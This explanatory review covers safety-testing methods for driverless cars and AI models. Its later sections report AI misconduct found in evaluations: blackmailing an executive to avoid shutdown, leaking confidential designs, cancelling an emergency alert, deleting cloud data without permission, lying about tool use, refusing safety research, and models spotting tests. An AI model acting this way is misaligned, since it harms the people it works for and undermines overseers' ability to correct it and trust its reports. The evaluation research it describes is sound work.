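Statisticians call this importance sampling. It weights each crash by how common its situation is in real traffic relative to the test. If a situation is 5,000 times as common in the test as in real traffic, each crash in that situation counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

Suppose a cut-in occurs on 1 of every 10,000 natural trips. Testers run 1,000 trips and arrange a cut-in on 500 of them. The car crashes on 50 of those trips and on none of the others.

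1. For a cut-in, p is 0.0001 and q is 0.5, so each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.
2. The 50 crashes have a total weight of 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01.
3. Dividing by all 1,000 trips gives 0.00001, or one crash in 100,000 trips.

The result matches the basic formula for a natural failure rate, which here multiplies the frequency of cut-ins (0.0001) by the chance of crashing in one (0.1). Testers who waited for natural cut-ins would need about five million trips to see 50 crashes.

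### Hostile traffic in Michigan

Feng and colleagues applied this to continuous traffic in 2021. They first built a simulation of natural traffic from recordings of human drivers on highways in dry, daylight conditions. Every second, each simulated driver chooses one of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. The probability of each choice matches how often human drivers made it at similar speeds and distances.

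The researchers then made one nearby vehicle more likely to endanger the tested car at selected moments. For each manoeuvre open to a nearby vehicle, they multiplied how often human drivers make it by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. They added these products for each vehicle, and the vehicle with the highest total became the challenger. They drew the challenger's manoeuvre from a mixture of natural behaviour and behaviour weighted towards danger, while all the other vehicles drove naturally. This changed less than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car. A trip can contain several such moments, and the trip's weight is the product of p/q at each one.

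Two simulated automated cars were tested on trips of 400 metres. Tests in hostile traffic recovered the first car's natural crash rate after 87,400 trips, while tests in natural traffic needed 43.9 million, about 500 times as many. For the second car, hostile traffic required 23,200 trips and natural traffic 141 million, about 6,000 times as many. The two methods also agreed, within the chosen precision, on the second car's rates for five types of collision.

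In the 2023 study, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when and how to challenge the car. In one highway simulation, about 0.3% of trips with these challenges ended in a crash, some 20,000 times the natural rate, but the weighted rate matched the natural one. They then tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, in virtual traffic on two test tracks. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 at Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test site. The researchers estimated that testing in natural traffic would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively.

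These results are strong evidence that the weighting works. But in both studies, the two simulations that agreed used the same model of natural traffic, so an error in that model would affect both simulations equally. The track tests had no natural result for comparison, because nobody could run 21 million tests with a real car.

Recent studies have used the method to compare Autoware's crash rate with that of human drivers. *TeraSim* (2025) estimates 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. More than half of the drop in the ratio comes from the second paper's higher figure for human crashes (3.00 per million miles instead of 1.86), not from fewer Autoware crashes.

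The hostile traffic also exposed specific faults. When another vehicle edged into a roundabout at a particular position, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it. The simulated test was good evidence for that fault and its fix, whether or not the estimated crash rate is right.

### What can make the estimate wrong

The cut-in example shows how large the errors can be. In each row after the first, one assumption fails and everything else stays the same.

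| What is wrong | Estimated crashes per million trips | True crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Cut-ins really occur in 1 of 1,000 trips | 10 | 100 |
| The test contains no cut-ins | 0 | 10 |
| The test omits pedestrians, who step out in 1 of 20,000 trips and whom the car hits 40% of the time | 10 | 30 |
| Real drivers cut in more gently, so only 1% of cut-ins cause a crash | 10 | 1 |
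| Real sensors fail in a tenth of the cut-ins that the simulated car survived | 10 | 19 |

An error in p makes the estimate wrong, and running more tests does not correct it. If a crash depends on two rare manoeuvres in succession and p is ten times too low for both, the estimate is a hundred times too low. The 2021 study had about 14,000 recorded lane changes, which is plenty for estimating p for ordinary ones. The closest and most dangerous lane changes must have been a small fraction of these, spread over many combinations of speed and distance.

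Testers do not need to predict accurately which manoeuvres will cause a crash. Feng and colleagues had to guess from standard models of driving how the tested car would react. A bad guess makes the test less efficient, because the hostile vehicles spend more time on harmless manoeuvres, but the weights still correct for how often each manoeuvre appears.

Autoware's estimated crash rate may depend heavily on the test set-up. The 2023 figure of 21 million natural tests at Mcity implies roughly one crash in 700,000 tests. In 2026, Liu and colleagues estimated one crash in about 330 miles in a simulation of the same site. The software version, the simulated drivers and the length of a test may all differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough that neither should be quoted as Autoware's crash rate without a description of the traffic.

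### Situations missing from the test

The weighting is valid only if the test gives some probability to every situation in which a natural crash could happen, because weighting cannot account for crashes that the test had no chance of producing. The results also do not show that these crashes are missing. In the pedestrian example, the estimate of 10 per million has the same margin of error as before, although the true rate is three times as high.

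Feng and colleagues met this condition mathematically by always leaving the challenger some chance of behaving naturally. But their method covers only what is in the simulation. Their simulated highway had no pedestrians, rain or darkness, and no driver could brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, though real drivers do in emergencies. The 2023 study added more complicated roads but still focused on road layout and the movements of other vehicles.

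A test can also include a situation but run too few trips of it. In the worked example, none of the 500 trips without a cut-in ended in a crash. By the 3/n rule, this is compatible with a crash rate of up to 0.6% on such trips, which is 600 times the estimate of 1 in 100,000. Each of those trips has a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would have raised the estimate to about 1 in 500. The calculation is reliable for crashes caused by cut-ins, but the testers need other evidence that the car is safe when nobody cuts in.

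This matters because automated cars may fail where a human driver would not. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. So they add a separate test of basic skills, with fixed scenarios of varying difficulty. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. In the scenario where a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases, but this doesn't estimate its crash rate on real roads, because the testers deliberately chose more of the difficult cases.

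### Simulated drivers and sensors

Weighting corrects for how often a manoeuvre happens, but not for how realistic it is. In the 2021 simulation, every lane change took one second and all drivers chose their manoeuvres independently. A real driver may take longer to change lanes, or pull back on noticing the other car. If the simulated cut-in is harsher than real ones, the testers will misestimate the chance of a crash even if they know exactly how often cut-ins happen.

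Liu and colleagues made their simulated drivers crash by having them occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle. They then adjusted how often this happened until the simulated mixture of crashes resembled real statistics. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because the researchers had tuned the simulation to crash statistics, this match mainly shows that the tuning worked. The comparison also concerns human drivers, and a model that reproduces collisions between people may not reproduce how people drive around an automated car.

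The Autoware estimates leave out crashes caused by sensor errors, such as failing to see a lorry in low sun. In both recent studies, the researchers gave the software the true positions of surrounding vehicles instead of making it find them with cameras and other sensors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding simulated sensor data. Simulated images would need checking even if they looked realistic, because artificial fog was a weak guide to how image models perform in real fog.

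A track test with real sensors avoids this problem but allows far fewer trials. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running its Full Self-Driving software, using a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases. Even if those cases had been drawn at random from real traffic, ten passes would be compatible with a failure chance of about 26%.

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests. Almost all reported some validation or measurement, but only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as both sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. A simulator can closely match real camera images and still wrongly predict whether the car crashes.

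### Comparing estimates with real crash records

The most direct check would be to estimate a driverless fleet's crash rate from provoked crashes, then compare it with the fleet's record on the road. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has such a road record. It reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025.

*Rise of the machines*, an independent analysis of part of this record by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that driverless Waymo cars had a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the finding is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is more than the 30 or so crashes needed to measure the rate to within 30%.

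These studies compare Waymo with human drivers, so they don't test whether a simulation of Waymo's own software can predict its crash rate. The Autoware estimates can't be checked against Waymo's record, because Autoware is a different system. For most other fleets, even the crash rate on the road is hard to calculate, since IIHS had mileage only for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving. Researchers could check a simulation's mix of crashes against such records, though a simulator might get the mix right and the overall rate wrong.

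The full comparison also requires counting crashes the same way in simulation and on the road. IIHS examined 736 public-road crashes from several companies and judged only 22% likely to be police-reportable. Counting every reported contact would therefore give a rate about four and a half times as high as counting only police-reportable crashes, even if the simulator reproduced the traffic perfectly.

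## Chat models: failure rates on difficult prompts compared with real use

It is hard to compare forecast failure rates with real ones for driverless cars, but easier for chat models, because developers can record huge numbers of real conversations and run a new model on old ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new versions of the model behind ChatGPT would misbehave, then counted the misbehaviour in real conversations after release. They also checked whether one of OpenAI's standard tests, which uses difficult prompts, would have predicted the same changes in misbehaviour.

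### Prompts that made earlier models fail

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test consists of real prompts (the text users send to a model) that OpenAI kept because they had made earlier models misbehave. This selection makes failures far more common than in ordinary use. The makers of ImageNet-A did much the same by keeping only photographs that one classifier got wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new model, warns that error rates on the test do not represent average use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning.

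The figures that Williams and colleagues give for GPT-5.1 show the size of the gap:

| Type of unsafe reply | On Challenging Prompts | In real use, per 100,000 replies | Times as common in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29.4% | 70.4 | about 420 |
| Graphic violence | 14.5% | 11.3 | about 1,280 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 | about 125 |
| Extremism | 0% | 2.0 | 0 |

No single conversion factor would turn the test results into rates in real use. In real use, sexual content was almost five times as common as graphic violence, but in the test it was less than half as common.

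The prompts may also be unreliable for comparing models, because selection may affect some models more than others. Suppose two models each fail on one prompt in 1,000 in ordinary use, but on different prompts. If a developer builds a test from the first model's failures, the first model will fail every prompt and the second almost none, although the two are equally safe in ordinary use. A new model can therefore look safer than an old one just because it fails on different prompts.

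### Replaying real conversations

The alternative that Williams and colleagues tested is deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
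3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Use another AI model, called a grader, to label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Situations in a uniform sample come up about as often as they do in use, so the result doesn't need the reweighting that results from provoked car crashes do. The main assumption is that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several replies.

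They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which 11 concerned harmful content and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until 21 April, so the final forecasts were blind, though not made entirely before release.

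The rates measured in real use have limits too. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well ask different things in temporary chats. The forecasts and the measured rates also relied on the same graders, so if the graders always fail to detect some kind of lie, it would be missing from both and the forecast would still look accurate.

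### Which failures became more common

For harmful content, the researchers could compare both methods across 27 changes from one model to the next. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

This difference is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model scored 0%, so the test could not predict any change. Without those three changes, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 out of 10. The simulation forecast extremism rates of only around one per 100,000, so each correct prediction there probably depended on one or two replies. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 and Challenging Prompts in 9.

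A larger problem with Challenging Prompts is that they often exaggerated improvements:

| New model | Type of unsafe reply | Change on Challenging Prompts | Change in real use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Self-harm | 4.7% to 1.3% | 5.0 to 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Help with non-violent crime | 7.7% to 0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |

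GPT-5.4 no longer helped with non-violent crime on any of the difficult prompts, but the rate at which it did so in real use fell by only about a seventh. One plausible reason is that a developer can fix the failures it knows about while users keep running into others. Some of these rates come from a few dozen cases or fewer, so the exact changes are uncertain. Still, a large improvement on known failures is weak evidence that a fix will work equally well in real use.

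Challenging Prompts also can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. The only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in these releases was "calculator hacking", which began with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The automated search of simulated replies found this behaviour in a retrospective check, so OpenAI could have known about it before release.

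The same search found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Assuming the search catches anything that appears at least ten times, the researchers concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about one reply in 35,000. They had only one real example for checking that assumption, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

### How accurate the forecast rates were

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 pairs, measured on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the rate is high or low. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

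The correlation is less impressive given how stable the rates are. Fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism, so even a crude forecast will get the broad pattern right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the published rates at about 0.88, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives 0.87.

The formal test had the same result. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average (p = 0.66, no evidence of an advantage).

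They point out that the simulation did better than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on rates chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before release which rates those will be. The simulation did better for only three of the other nine rates.

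Individual forecasts ranged from excellent to badly wrong:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it more than tripled. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. A developer that trusted the forecast might have stopped working on a problem that was getting worse.

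OpenAI studied its own models, using its own graders and private conversations that outsiders can't inspect. It registered its forecasts publicly, which is a partial safeguard. The researchers also disclosed corrections that made their method look worse. They had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting this helped raise the p-value for the comparison with the previous model from 0.20 to 0.66. Another correction strengthened the forecasts based on Challenging Prompts. The simulation still did better than these forecasts for six of nine kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

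The forecasts from Challenging Prompts were also rather crude. The researchers converted test scores into rates by fitting a separate line for each kind of content, using only three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. Data from more earlier models might give better conversions, so the result is stronger evidence against forecasting from a few past scores in this way than against difficult prompts in general.

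### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the model's real operating conditions. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on real conversations it had after release. Because the model and the kind of conversation are the same, any gap between that simulation and GPT-5.4's real rates must come from the conditions or from chance. The gap between the simulations with old and new conversations shows the effect of changed use.

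Suppose the forecast from old conversations is 10 per 100,000, a simulation with new conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 24. The forecast is then too low by a factor of 2.4, which is the product of a factor of 1.2 from the change in conversations and a factor of 2 from the simulation's unrealistic conditions. The two errors can also cancel. If the simulation had given 5 and the real rate had been 10, the forecast would have been exactly right even though each error was a factor of 2.

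For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulated conditions. If the simulation had matched real conditions perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation used different software from ChatGPT to generate replies, a mismatch they have since corrected. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

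However, the way people use models changes over time. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that when it ran GPT-5.5 on the model's own conversations using the improved simulation, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. This error measures only how realistic the simulated conditions are. The simulation had changed too much since OpenAI made its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 to check them fairly.

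OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors affecting both tend to cancel. This method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5. The simulation produced no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because the previous study predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and it became more common instead.

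### Whether the model can recognise a test

Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users trying out the model.

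A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested otherwise, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before replying, for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Such statements appeared in 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming (deception or sabotage in pursuit of a hidden aim), but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. None appeared in a set of mathematics problems that the detector almost always recognised as a test.

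Even the simulated conversations differ from real ones. A reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that these thoughts are rarer in the simulation because unexpected events, such as tool errors, prompt them.

These figures show that traditional tests are easy to recognise, but not whether a model behaves differently when it believes a situation is real. They also do little to explain the poor forecasts from Challenging Prompts, which was not among the tests measured. Its prompts come from real conversations, so they probably look real. The way OpenAI selected them is a more likely explanation for the poor forecasts.

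### Repeating the method with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its makers offered free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to have their conversations published. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with rates in real use. Sheahan and Carroll also worked on the main study, so their paper tests the method on other data but is not an independent replication.

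The forecasts were rougher but still useful, with about 95% falling within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the main study's similar experiment with three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 also appeared at close to its real rate with WildChat, although the original conversations came from much older models.

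Most of WildChat's conversations are short, and few involve the long tasks with tools that agents now perform. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with such tasks, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, the average error was about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. A few failures that hardly appeared in one set of conversations may have inflated that average. It still makes sense that the errors were larger for these six kinds, because a model has little chance to lie about a tool in a conversation that doesn't call for one.

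Outsiders also can't usually see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts, so a grader may need to see the reasoning to detect them.

### A provoked test that gives the same ranking

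Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to human oversight. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four developers, to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They used GPT-5.4 to flag replies that contained anything misaligned, then ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged.

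Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores, though Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names from release dates. The models ranked in almost the same order in ordinary, often trivial conversations as in Petri's scenarios, which were built to provoke serious failures. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

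Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and do not know which is correct. WildChat may detect a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how a model acts when the stakes are high. If so, Petri's contrived scenarios and everyday conversations measure much the same thing, and either could be used to rank models. The more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as made-up facts or poor judgement about when to refuse, largely determine Petri's overall score. In that case, the agreement is weak evidence about the rare, serious failures that Petri was designed to find.

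General improvement seems the more likely explanation for much of the agreement, because newer models tended to do better on both tests. As with the image classifiers, such improvement can make two tests agree even if they measure different faults. Comparing models of similar age and overall quality would be more informative, as would separate Petri scores for deception and for ordinary mistakes.

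The judging may also be biased, since an OpenAI model assessed both OpenAI's models and its competitors'. Using an older OpenAI model, o3, as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could share the same bias.

Sheahan and Carroll did not check the WildChat or Petri ranking against real failure rates across the four developers. They could make that check for OpenAI's models, where WildChat's rankings for individual kinds of misbehaviour had an average correlation of only 0.57 with the real rankings. That task was harder than ranking models overall, because it involved just five models from one developer. Even so, the close match between the WildChat and Petri rankings is not evidence that either test would rank models correctly by their failures in use.

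### Agents and very rare failures

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may read files, run commands and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task, and each result affects its next step. Letting an unreleased model repeat these actions on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools in their study of about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees.

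At first, a detector comparing a real and a simulated transcript mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had also refined both the imitation and the detector over eight rounds, so a new detector might do better. In a later test described in the GPT-5.6 system card, a detector chose the simulated transcript as the real one 42% of the time.

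Some evidence suggests that these simulations can predict changes in real use. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol showed serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' real use. But some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of Sol, which made the forecast easier. In a September simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI cautions that such results do not directly measure safety outside the company, where people use the models differently.

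OpenAI says the study's simulations could not be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it, but the failure would happen about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

How much this matters depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the move from measuring failures on difficult prompts towards measuring their rates in real use, arguing that hateful replies matter little if they are rare in practice. That is reasonable for hateful replies, but not for detailed help with a deadly weapon, where one failure could be a disaster. Developers still need difficult prompts to find out whether a model can fail in this way at all.

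## AI agents in contrived dilemmas: the blackmail experiments

An agent with access to a company's email can do harm that a chat model can't, but there are few records of agents doing serious harm on their own initiative. Researchers therefore invent situations in which an agent might. In June 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the best-known experiment of this kind. The experiment gave AI models harmless jobs at fictional companies, then arranged events so that a harmful act seemed the only way to avoid replacement or pursue their goals.

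### A threat, a secret and no honest way out

In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a real computer and managed the email of an invented company called Summit Bridge. Its instructions were to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut it down and replace it with a system with a more global focus. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair. With seven minutes left before the shutdown, the model listed five options, including accepting the shutdown and asking Kyle to discuss it. It chose to send him a veiled threat.

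Anthropic then supplied similar emails as plain text to 16 models from several developers and ran each condition 100 times per model. The emails ruled out the honest alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would share his views. This concentrated misbehaviour in a single act that the researchers could count. They had also reworded the prompts repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave.

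The scenario combined two pressures, the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's. To test the threat alone, the researchers gave the model no goal and described its successor as having the same priorities but better performance. To test a goal conflict alone, they used a different scenario, in which an agent at a military contractor could leak confidential designs to a supposed rival that shared the agent's goal. The emails included a guarantee that the contractor would not replace the agent. The table gives the results for six of the 16 models.

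| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, threat of replacement only | Leak, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick produced the only leak. This is good evidence that the pressures caused the behaviour within these scenarios. But the models responded to them very differently. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each blackmailed Kyle 80% of the time under both pressures, but only Grok did so when the threat of replacement was the only pressure. Qwen3 blackmailed him a tenth as often as Claude Opus 4 but leaked designs more often.

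When both pressures were present, explicit rules against blackmail and leaking cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its leak rate from 96% to 75%.

In a more extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the agent could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Anthropic left out models that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of runs where they had no motive to do so, since they might have misunderstood the scenario. Nine of the ten remaining models cancelled the alert in some runs, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 65%.

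Anthropic described this last scenario as extremely contrived and acknowledged limits to the others. Real agents usually have more options than failing or causing harm. The prompts also put the important facts close together, which may have encouraged the models to use all of them. The company knew of no case of such behaviour in real use and did not expect it to be common.

The 96% is the failure rate in one situation, not a natural failure rate. Nobody has measured how often an agent discovers a secret about the person about to replace it and has no honest way to object. Anthropic thought it unlikely that any of its exact scenarios would occur.

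### When the model takes the situation for real

To test whether evaluation awareness affected the results, Anthropic added a notice telling Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model stated that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and an evaluation 64.8% of the time. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called evaluations.

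This does not prove that the belief caused the blackmail, because the model's own reasoning determined which group each run fell into. Suppose the model reasons hastily in some runs, and in those runs misses both the signs of a test and the ethical objections to blackmail that it catches when it reasons carefully. The runs labelled "real" would then contain far more blackmail even if the belief had no effect. As Anthropic points out, a model's written reasoning may also be an inaccurate account of how it reached its decision.

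The effect of the notice is clearer, because the researchers controlled it. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in at least 86% of runs when it faced replacement. With it, the rate was at most about 30%, even counting every run in which the model reached no conclusion as blackmail. Asking the question seems to have made the model more cautious, because the rate was well below 86% even in the runs it called real.

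A better experiment would change only the model's belief about whether it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original study, mentions one that comes close. Researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents evaluation awareness in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. The work by OpenAI and Apollo on suppressing a model's reasoning about tests found an effect in the same direction.

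This is stronger evidence that recognising a test reduces misbehaviour, although suppressing one kind of internal activity may disturb others. It also suggests that recognising the test only partly explains Claude Sonnet 4.5's good score, since 7% is still far below Claude Opus 4's 96%.

The effect may be reversed for other kinds of failure. Abdelnabi and colleagues found in 2025 that models complied more readily with harmful prompts that seemed to have no real consequences. A test that looks artificial could therefore make a model appear either safer or more dangerous than it is.

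Testers can also try to make the whole setting more convincing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. When it used the simulation to rerun tasks from its own staff's use of Claude, models could not reliably tell the results from the originals. They could still pick out tests of alignment, because the tasks were distinctive. According to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, none of three Claude models sabotaged safety research in the simulation, though two frequently refused to take part in the research.

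Anthropic had suggested that more realistic scenarios might produce more misbehaviour. AISI's result is only weak evidence against that, because the models were newer and could easily avoid the dilemma by refusing. AISI also notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

### Objections to the scenarios

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted the signs made by his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted them. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that many studies of scheming similarly rely on anecdotes, lack proper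 controls and prompt the model towards the behaviour of interest.

Two of these criticisms apply only partly to the blackmail experiment. Anthropic reported rates over 100 runs as well as striking transcripts, and its control condition showed that models did not blackmail anyone merely because they came across a secret. The criticism that the prompts were leading is stronger. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the scenario blocked other ways of meeting the goal and put heavy pressure on the model. They conclude that the experiment shows models can behave this way but reveals little about how often they would in a less contrived situation. Anthropic describes the experiment's limits in largely the same way.

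Another useful control would replace the menacing story with a harmless one. In an example from Summerfield and colleagues, a model is told to recommend one dessert but is given information that another is better. If it wavers between the two, wavering between finishing a task and shutting down may also result only from contradictory instructions. The condition without an assigned goal partly answers this objection, because several models still blackmailed Kyle in it.

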